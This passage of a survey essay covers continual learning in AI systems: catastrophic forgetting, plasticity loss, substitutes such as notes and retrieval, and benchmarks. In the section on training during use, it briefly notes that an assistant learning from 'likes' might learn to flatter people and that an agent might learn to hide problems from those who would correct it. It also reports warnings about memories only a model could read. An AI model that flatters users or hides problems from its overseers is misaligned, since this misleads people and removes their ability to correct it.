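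How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a language model with both methods on maths, science questions and tool use. When both methods reached the same skill on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in two families of language models, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, and traced it to the use of the model's own answers.

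Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task. A curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already tends to give, so it usually finds a solution that shifts them only a little. The relationship is useful, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in the two-weight model (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same answer on B, yet only one still gives the right answer on A.

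### Loss of plasticity

A network that never forgot anything could still become a poor learner. Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, tested this in *Nature* with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They made a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses or stop signs and school buses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower the score.

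On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and some did worse. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, so the networks had become worse at learning.

In a second experiment, a network began with five categories of images and received five more at a time until it had 100. At each stage, it was compared with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories. The experienced network was better at first, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Another experiment trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement-learning method coped until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, the robot improved for about 3 million steps before its performance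 collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt.

Inside the failing networks, many units had become dormant, which means that they hardly responded to any input. Others had become near copies of each other, and the weights had often grown large. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training:

1. For each unit in the network's hidden layers, the software keeps a running usefulness score, u. After each update, the new score is 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights). A unit scores low if it is usually quiet or if later units barely use its output.
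2. Now and then, the software picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, ignoring units that it has replaced recently.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The fresh unit therefore has no effect on the output until training finds a use for it.

The replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 categories, the method replaced about one unit in the 512-unit final layer every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and the method also did best on the ImageNet pairs.

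Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continuing source of randomness, though their results also somewhat support simpler methods. L2 regularisation, which just pulls every weight towards zero, adds no randomness, yet networks that used it kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It did less well on the walking robot, where very small weights kept the agent from settling on good behaviour.

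### Do large language models lose plasticity too?

In 2024, a systematic study of language models was too expensive. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes a smaller study, using models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting parameters that only represent the vocabulary. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it improved, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese was always new to the model.

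At first, experience with other languages often helped. The largest model's Vietnamese score improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually every model started to get worse at learning Vietnamese, the smallest ones immediately after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks. By this formula, a model ten times as large can train on about 6.7 times as many tasks before it starts to decline. A model with a billion parameters should start to decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly matches an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. But the formula doesn't predict how severe the decline will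 be, and the effects in these experiments were small. The largest model was also tiny by current standards, so applying the formula to the leading models would be a guess.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, which is evidence against a suggestion Lampinen mentions, that plasticity loss is an artefact of sudden switches between tasks. The researchers used layer normalisation and weight decay, two standard techniques that Lampinen credits with reducing plasticity loss, but these didn't eliminate it.

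Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not find a single cause either. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units went dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, the share of dormant units stopped rising while learning kept getting worse. Resetting dormant units would therefore probably not be enough for language models. *FIRE* (2026) reports that resetting all of a language model's weights before further training restores plasticity but loses so much knowledge that the model does worse than one that has plasticity loss.

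### The big world argument

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually, think a developer can't avoid these problems by training a model on everything once. According to the "big world hypothesis", which they discuss in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can hold only an approximation. The best approximation depends on the agent's current situation, so the agent has to keep updating it.

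If the two-weight model also has to learn a third task, C, with input (0, 1) and target 0, no pair of weights solves all three tasks. B requires w1 to be 0 and C requires w2 to be 0, but A requires them to add up to 2. The best fixed compromise, by squared error, is (2/3, 2/3), which is wrong by 2/3 on every task. If each task lasts for a month, a model that keeps learning can get the current one right for most of that month, even though none of the tasks ever changes.

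*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the job of a small agent in a big world as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. Some forgetting is therefore desirable, but catastrophic forgetting means the agent has discarded the wrong information.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that however large developers make an agent, the world will always contain more than the agent does, because the agent is part of the world. In their mathematical version of the argument, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But the goal they set for the agent is to keep finding new behaviour that it can learn to predict. An agent that stops learning is bound to do badly at that, so the proof is weak evidence about an agent whose goal is, say, to do a firm's accounts.

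The general argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much a frozen model loses. If the details that don't fit in the model rarely matter, occasional retraining may be enough. The argument also doesn't require the updates to be in the weights. The next section considers how well notes and other substitutes can replace weight updates.

### Is forgetting curable?

According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments don't establish this. In the ImageNet experiment, the researchers tested each network only on its current pair of categories. In the experiment with 100 categories, they kept training the network on the old categories to study plasticity instead of forgetting. Continual backpropagation avoids resetting useful units, but gradient descent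 can still overwrite their weights.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's wider plan, in which every part of the agent learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves at each correction. The system learns these step sizes too, so it could learn to protect important weights by moving them slowly.

In the two-weight model, this would face the same trade-off as elastic weight consolidation. A small step size for w1 would protect A but slow down B. No step size for w2 would help, because learning B never changes w2. But if A came up again from time to time, those encounters would serve as replay, and the model could reach (0, 2). An agent in a long stream of experience would often meet old situations again, so Sutton may be right about many practical cases. The hard cases are important skills that are rarely needed, such as knowing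 what to do in a fire.

### The case for learning from experience

In the interview, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary. He makes the case more fully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. They argue that human writing is a limited source of training data, because developers have used much of the best of it and it can't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. An agent that acts and observes the results produces new data, which gets more useful as the agent gets better.

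The main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human work and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It used a proof checker to identify which attempts had succeeded.

Silver and Sutton want agents to live in long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what they already recognise as good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted.

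The essay claims that a system can go beyond human examples by learning from its own attempts, and that it has to go on learning while people use it. AlphaProof is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second, because a developer can do that kind of training before release and then freeze the weights. The health assistant is a better example of the second, because nobody could have known one user's sleep patterns in advance. However, Silver and Sutton allow in a footnote that the agent might adapt through its context instead of its weights.

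### Training a model while people use it

Even if forgetting and plasticity loss were solved, companies would still face several practical problems, including unreliable feedback from users. A user may correct a model that was right, or feed it falsehoods on purpose. Feedback can also come late. An AI bookkeeper's mistake in March may be discovered only at the end of the year, after thousands of other decisions, which makes it hard to know which one to change. Learning from real consequences, as Silver and Sutton prefer, helps when there is a clear consequence to measure. But the signals they suggest include "likes", and an assistant that learns from those might well learn to flatter people.

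Privacy is another problem. If a shared model learned from a confidential contract that a lawyer pasted into a session, it might reveal the terms to another user. If the client later asked for the information to be removed, the company couldn't simply delete a file, because training spreads what the model learns across many weights.

Giving every user a separate copy would reduce this risk, but a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte even at one byte per weight, so a million users would need a million terabytes. Companies would also lose the savings from running many users' requests through the same weights at once. Storing only the differences would take far less space. For example, one of Lin and colleagues' updates to 500 memory slots changes about half a million numbers. Lampinen thinks that obstacles like these, more than any failure of the methods, often keep developers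 from combining notes, retrieval and weight updates.

The most serious problem may be safety testing. Before a release, a developer can test whether a model helps with dangerous requests, deceives its users or misuses its tools, but the results apply only to the weights that were tested. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single unchanging model. If the weights change every day, Monday's test results are for a model that is no longer in use by Friday. If each user has a separate copy, there could be millions of models to test.

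Further training can accidentally undo a model's good behaviour. In a 2024 study listed by Harmon and colleagues, Li and Lee found that continued training of finished chat models damaged both their abilities and their alignment (how well they behave as their developers intend). A developer could rerun the safety tests after every update, but thorough tests take time. Holding back each update until it passes would be safer, but the model would then learn in batches instead of continuously.

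Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting for long periods with little human intervention bring greater risks. They also think continual learning could make AI safer, since an agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, and developers could correct a badly chosen goal before it did much harm. They admit this offers no guarantee. Correction also depends on people noticing the problem and objecting, which they can't do if the agent has learned to hide it.

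## Can notes, long contexts and frequent retraining take the place of continual learning?

Training a released model is expensive and hard to test, so developers have good reason to leave its weights unchanged and give it experience in some other form. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has argued since June 2025 that these substitutes fall well short of continual learning. By then, Patel (2025) had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for his show. He asked models to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and write essays with him a passage at a time. Models ought to be good at these tasks, which are short and have text as input and output, but he rated their work 5 out of 10.

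Patel was more bothered that the models didn't get better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about his taste and his audience. Rewriting a model's instructions produced nothing like that improvement. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, make a mistake and go home, and then writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone either. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

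In a more encouraging example, he wrote an essay with a model. Its first few suggestions were bad, so he rewrote those paragraphs himself and showed it the results. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions became good. The model could pick up his style within a session, but lost it when the session ended.

Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning within a year, but that the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years.

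His forecast has since changed a great deal, but his complaint hardly has. In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected superintelligence by 2030. AI research, like mathematics, has many well-defined problems with checkable answers, so he thinks AIs will soon automate it. A year earlier, he had called it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". (The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematical problems, including Navier–Stokes, that each carry a $1 million prize.)

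In a 2025 reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the diagnosis. He suspected that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would fix models' performance on the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use. He also thought that in most useful work, other weaknesses held models back first. In software engineering, for example, he thought they usually failed because they were confused or bad at carrying out plans.

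### Learning with frozen weights

The simplest substitute for training is to put examples in the context window. A model shown ten invoices, each with the account it belongs to, will usually file the eleventh correctly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he had seen this in very early language models. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data it had never seen. Training had given it a general ability to pick up patterns, which it could apply to the new list.

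This works because the model stores numbers, called keys and values, for every token it reads. To produce the next token, it compares its current state with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The stored numbers, called the KV cache, act rather like temporary weights. They preserve a lot of detail but normally last only as long as the session. Users also report that models get worse at using the whole context when it grows very long. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use longer ones.

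Retrieval keeps material outside the context window until the model needs it. Typically, software cuts documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and pastes them into the context. This preserves the original wording, and the collection can be far larger than any context window.

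An AI bookkeeper with retrieval could find last year's email about a supplier that invoices twice, but it might miss the email if the supplier had since changed its name. Retrieval does even worse when the answer isn't in any one passage. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman, co-founder of Engram, says this is common with questions about people, teams and priorities. A new employee eventually works out whose approval really matters, even if no company document explains it.

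Notes let the model record such conclusions itself. After a month, the bookkeeper might write, "Check Harlow's invoices for duplicates." Developers also use skill files, which contain instructions for a procedure and sometimes code. The harness loads these files when they are relevant. Anthropic introduced them for Claude in October 2025. A note preserves a lesson using very few resources, and people can read, correct or delete it, which they can't easily do with a change to the weights. But a note usually omits the evidence behind the lesson, along with anything the model failed to notice or couldn't put into words. If Harlow fixes its billing system, the model may keep following the note for years.

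Notes now help with some of the work that Patel complained about. An advertisement in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes how his team uses an AI agent called Grok Bot. The agent matches his comments to moments in a transcript, consults a file of his preferences, suggests edits and sends him its best candidates for clips. A paid endorsement is weak evidence of quality, and Patel still employs editors. But it suggests that an agent with a preference file can do part of a job that had seemed to require learning.

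In compaction, the model summarizes a conversation that has become too long, and the harness replaces most of the conversation with the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement the two had worked hard on, because the summary omitted the reason for it. Without the reason, the code presumably looked like a mistake. A good compaction system can still be very useful, and Astra got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that included one.

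### Fitting six months into the window

If compaction discards too much, an alternative is to keep everything in context. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become really useful. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel asks whether a model could hold all six months in its context, and argues that this would take too much memory.

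The essay uses Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, to show how much memory long contexts need. Its KV cache grows by 320 kilobytes for every token. A bookkeeper who read and wrote 30,000 tokens a day would get through 3.75 million in 125 working days, or about six months. The cache would then take up about 1.2 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model itself, and each bookkeeper would need a separate one. Video uses about a million tokens an hour, so a three-hour interview would take up nearly as much space as the bookkeeper's six months of work.

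Training stores far less per token. Llama's 70 billion weights have 16 bits each, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it kept an average of

(70 billion × 16) ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

A token in the context window takes up about 35 million times as much space as a token of training data does in the model's weights. Patel argues that this compression is a large part of what makes learning useful, because it forces the model to keep general lessons instead of a transcript. He cites people who can remember tables of random numbers for years but struggle with metaphors and abstractions. The storage figures don't establish this, since the context cache may contain a lot of redundant numbers, but they do show why a company would rather not keep every employee's whole history in the window.

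Amodei is less worried, and told Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning and that longer contexts are an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Llama 3 is also an old model, and researchers have found ways to compress the cache or have the model consult only parts of it, so the cost of a six-month context will probably fall. A model would still have to use that context well, which is harder to predict from memory prices.

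### Turning experience into weights

Test-time training temporarily changes a model's weights for the task at hand. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT tried it in 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. For each puzzle, their software used one of the worked examples as a practice question and the others as hints. It made more practice questions by rotating and reflecting the grids, then trained a small set of added weights on them before answering the real question. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public validation puzzles, and its accuracy was up to six times that of a comparable model without the extra training. This is good evidence that changing weights can help with a novel problem, but it isn't continual learning, because the software discards the added weights after each puzzle.

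SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, makes the change last. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. The software trains a copy of the model on this material and tests the copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. If the copy does well, the software trains the original to write more material of that kind, so the model learns to write useful study notes for itself.

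Before reading the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5%, even though they contained the answers. Adding implications of the passages that the model wrote without practice raised it to 39.7%, ones written by the much larger GPT-4.1 to 46.3%, and ones the model wrote after practice to 47.0%. So a model trained on information in one form may struggle to recall it in another. SEAL didn't solve forgetting, though, and the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as it took in new ones. Testing each set of implications also took 30 to 45 seconds, because the software had to train and test a copy of the model.

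Titans, a design from Google researchers Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni, builds the learning into the model. Alongside the usual attention mechanism is a small network that serves as memory, and its weights change while the model reads. The memory, M, learns to return the right value for each key. Leaving out a term that carries momentum from earlier updates, the rule is

new M = (1 − α) × M − θ × gradient

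The gradient depends on the size of the memory's error. Suppose M is a single number that starts at 0 and should turn a key of 1 into a value of 2. With squared error, the gradient is −4. If θ is 0.25 and α is 0, M rises to 1. When the same pair is repeated, the error is smaller and the gradient is −2, so M rises by only 0.5, to 1.5. Surprising inputs therefore change the memory more than familiar ones. α controls forgetting. At α = 0.1, a memory of 1.5 would fade to 1.35 during a step with zero gradient.

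The team reported that Titans could handle contexts of more than 2 million tokens. Behrouz and colleagues followed it in 2025 with Nested Learning, which treats a network as a set of learners that update at different speeds. In their test model, Hope, some parts change quickly as text comes in and others more slowly, which should protect older knowledge. The published experiments used models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters. Titans' memory served one long text at a time, so the results are better evidence for a larger short-term memory than for a memory that could last through a career.

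Compressing text into weights loses detail. In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues described a model that keeps training on its context as it reads. At 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention and predicted text about as well, but it was much worse at finding a specific item buried in the text. A bookkeeper needs to know both how a supplier usually behaves and the exact number on a particular invoice, so a practical system would probably combine weight updates with retrieval. The sparse memory updates that Lin and colleagues tested are another way to store such details.

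On-policy self-distillation is meant to transfer what a model learned in a session into its weights. It uses two copies of the model, a teacher that still has the session in its context and a student that doesn't. The student attempts a task, and at each token the software compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. Suppose the session showed that a certain manager prefers phone calls. The teacher might give "call" a probability of 95% where the student gives it 20%, and training would raise the student's figure. Nobody has to score the finished work, and each token provides some feedback. But once the student has made a serious mistake, the teacher's feedback becomes less useful, because the teacher would never have been in that position.

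Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, found that training on new knowledge damaged a model's earlier behaviour, and that on-policy distillation recovered it. But Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, warns that both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates for one company or task. He says reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but changes the weights too little to add much new knowledge. His remarks are reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of Patel's September 2026 discussion with three AI researchers, and are a practitioner's summary rather than a published experiment. If he is right, a method that looks safe after one update can still fail over the many updates needed in a year of work.

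Patel also suggests "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation of its work and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, could probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, partly because it played dozens of imagined games for every real move. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. According to Sequoia Capital, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", which fits their big world hypothesis. Their objection seems strongest against dreaming and weaker against SEAL, whose study notes start from a real passage.

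### Systems already in use

Some companies do update a model's weights based on how customers use it. Cursor, which makes programming software, has a model called Tab that suggests edits. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. 张 says Cursor tests an updated version of another model, Composer, every five hours and releases it only if it does better on an internal benchmark.

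This does count as learning after release, and for Composer it happens several times a day. Tab, however, learns what programmers in general accept, and one programmer's unusual preference will have almost no effect on it, whereas a person can learn a manager's preference from a single irritated email. Patel observes that successful systems of this kind have all pooled data from huge numbers of users, because weight updates need so many examples.

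Engram is trying to serve the smaller groups. It trains separate sets of added weights for individual teams, using their documents and their conversations with AI agents. Its other co-founder, Jessy Lin, led the research on sparse memory updates described in the previous section. Biderman told Sequoia Capital that a model trained this way can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best frontier models would use 100,000, since it doesn't have to search and reread the company's files. He was describing selected examples of his own product on an investor's podcast, so the figure may not be typical. The saving is plausible for questions that come up every day, but it would be smaller for facts that keep changing, which Biderman admits are hard to put into weights.

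Engram's founders would still let models use notes. Biderman says people benefit from sticky notes too, and the hard part is choosing what a model should absorb and what it should look up. The company needs access to a model's weights, so it can work with open models but needs the developer's cooperation for closed ones.

### New releases as slow learning

A developer and its successive models can be treated as a single learner. For example, if customers find that a model is bad at spreadsheets, staff can collect examples and build practice tasks so that the next model is better at spreadsheets. The system as a whole has then learned, even though no individual model learned anything after release. Training each new model on old and new data together also avoids much of the forgetting that training on new data alone can cause.

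More frequent releases would make retraining look more like continual learning. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that the forecast had depicted developers fine-tuning their models every week and eventually every day, with more and more data from real jobs. According to 张, the researchers in Patel's September discussion expected the interval between releases to shrink from about three months to weeks, days and eventually hours. One of them, Beren Millidge, added that a model eventually stops improving if a developer keeps training it on top of the same base, so companies still have to start again with a new base. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes frequent releases, which may feel like continual learning to customers, from a model that updates itself after detecting its own failures.

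A firm's private knowledge is the clearest example of what new model releases leave out. A law firm won't usually let a developer train a shared model on its clients' files, so the next model will have no more information about those clients than the last one. Even without confidentiality restrictions, two firms may want the same job done in opposite ways, so no single set of habits would suit both.

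Other knowledge is too minor to justify a training run. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because it mattered how the biologist's lab prepared its slides, and the next small task would need another training run. A human assistant could learn both tasks from a few corrections.

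Practice before release also works best when a model can repeat a task thousands of times. A thousand copies can all try to fix the same software, but they can't all fight the same court case or run for the same Senate seat. In cases like these, results may take years, and nobody can rerun events to find out which decision mattered. Patel therefore thinks models will have to learn many skills from scarce real-world experience.

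In December 2025, Patel argued that teaching models individual programs such as Excel would be pointless if they were about to learn on the job. That seems too strong, because people go to school and then learn at work, and companies can save a lot of effort by teaching common tools once. Amodei later told Patel that developers don't need to cover every skill, because practice tasks are meant to produce general abilities, as training on a wide range of text did for language.

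Sometimes full retraining isn't possible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations appeared over five years. The machines produced too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Predicting maintenance is much narrower than bookkeeping, but the study shows that weight updates can already be worthwhile when both the task and the feedback are clear.

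### Would better notes be enough?

The case for substitutes is strongest in programming. Amodei told Patel that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints about Claude Code. The model can just read code that a human programmer might need six months to understand. He thought pre-release training and learning in context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, and would get most of the way there even if not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly called Patel's complaint a systems problem rather than a learning problem. He expected better context management in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

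Patel replied to Amodei that programming is unusual because the code acts as a memory. Most of what a programmer needs to know about a program is in its files. By contrast, a video editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long may exist only in the editor's head. This is a good objection, although old recordings and their finished edits would contain a lot of evidence of that sense. Amodei suggested that a model could study them, along with viewers' comments, and ask the staff questions.

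The saxophone comparison has a similar weakness. A student who reads notes has never felt the instrument, but a language model that rereads a transcript of text work gets nearly everything it got the first time, provided the whole transcript fits in its context window. The comparison fits better when compaction has reduced the transcript to a page of advice, or when the work involves sights, sounds and movements that the record leaves out. *Continual Learning*, an essay about AGI, distinguishes between storing experiences and learning from them, which requires a system to generalise and adapt. Models do some of this in context, and the dispute is about whether they can keep doing it as the record grows.

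The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Amodei said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. Greenblatt thought the best route might be to extend in-context learning, perhaps with memories in a form that only the model could read. He warned that such memories would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, because people could no longer check them.

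An employer could test the disagreement by giving two copies of one model the same job for six months. Both would have equal computing budgets and the best available notes, retrieval and long context, but only one would update its weights from the experience. Each month, both would do new work that no existing note covered, and the employer would grade it without knowing which copy had done it. Video editing would be a good job to use, because much of the skill is hard to write down.

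If the frozen copy kept improving until the employer had no preference between it and a human editor with six months' experience, Patel would be wrong that the weights need to change. If it levelled off while the other copy went on improving, he would have strong evidence that some skills can't be captured in notes. If the frozen copy beat the other copy but was still much worse than the human, the result would be harder to interpret, because it might mean only that today's methods of updating weights damage the model more than they teach it.

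## How is continual learning measured, and how do current systems score?

A model can do well on every task in a long series without learning anything from it, because it may have been good at that kind of work from the start. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, gives the example of a series of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A strong model might solve nearly all of them, but the problems are unrelated, so solving one doesn't help with the next. A weaker system that improved with every task could learn far more and still end with a lower total score.

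Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, therefore wants tests to use a sequence of related tasks, with feedback and room for improvement. Testers should run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory erased after every task. The difference between the two results measures the effect of experience. ARC-AGI-3 lets players apply what they learned on earlier levels to later ones, but its score compares a model with people, not with the same model without memory of earlier levels.

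### Forgetting and transfer

Researchers already had measures for networks that train on one task after another. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato used three of them in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Let R(i, j) be a network's accuracy on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i, and let T be the number of tasks. Then:

final average accuracy = average of R(T, j) over all T tasks

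backward transfer = average of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over tasks 1 to T − 1

forward transfer = average of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over tasks 2 to T

Here b(j) is the accuracy on task j of a network with random weights.

Suppose a network learns to identify birds, then trees, then mushrooms. Immediately after training on each, it scores 90% on birds, 88% on trees and 92% on mushrooms. After all three rounds of training, it scores 60%, 75% and 92%. Its final average accuracy is (60 + 75 + 92) ÷ 3, or 75.7%. It has lost 30 points on birds and 13 on trees, so its backward transfer is (−30 − 13) ÷ 2, or −21.5 points. Backward transfer excludes mushrooms because the network learned nothing after them.

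Forward transfer measures how much training on earlier tasks improves a network's score on a new task before it trains on that task. If a network with random weights would get 10% on both trees and mushrooms, but this one got 14% and 22% before training on each, its forward transfer is (4 + 12) ÷ 2, or 8 percentage points.

None of these numbers is enough on its own to judge a system. A network that never learned anything would have a backward transfer of zero, because it would have nothing to forget. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 20-task runs, final average accuracy was 67.8%, backward transfer was +0.4 points and forward transfer was −0.8 points. That network forgot almost nothing, but its earlier training gave it no head start on later tasks.

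The measures fit language models less well. A language model with random weights can't write a sentence, so comparing a trained model with it would mostly measure how much ordinary training helps. Asawa also objects that the usual tests give too little weight to how much experience a system needs, and that remembering a fact isn't the same as doing the next job better.

### Continual Learning Bench

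*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduced six tasks for measuring continual learning. Each is a series of related problems with a hidden structure that a system can discover as it works. Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that remembering earlier problems should help with later ones.

| Task | Length | What a system can learn |
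|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels are in use, including temporarily silent ones |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 bug fixes | How two software projects are organised |
| Cohort studies | 20 sets of patient data | What affects survival with a fictional disease |
| Database exploration | 40 questions | Where the data is and what its labels mean |
| Exploitable poker | 120 hands | How three types of opponent play |
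| Sales prediction | 12 forecasts | How demand grows at three furniture shops |

In the database task, the system answers questions about Amazon product reviews, such as how many electronics reviews come from verified purchases. It has to work out the database's structure for itself. The column for verified purchases has the name "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

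reward = 1 − queries used ÷ 15

A system that remembers what "vrf" means can answer the question with one query and score 0.93, while one that has to find out again might need three queries and score 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes. For example, it gains a column of updated electronics prices but keeps the old column. A system that relies on its old notes gets no error message, because its query still runs and returns a price. Its only sign of a problem is the feedback that its answer was wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that models often kept mistaken early beliefs despite such feedback.

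To separate learning from initial ability, the benchmark calculates:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without it) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without it)

On the database task, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without it. Its normalised gain was about 44%, meaning that experience closed that much of the gap between 0.205 and the maximum score of 1.

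The next table gives results averaged over all six tasks. Normalised reward compares each system with GPT-5.4 without memory, while gain compares the system with itself without memory. "Full history" keeps the whole record in the context window for as long as it fits. With "Own notes", the model keeps a notepad. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons.

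| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
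| Own notes | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

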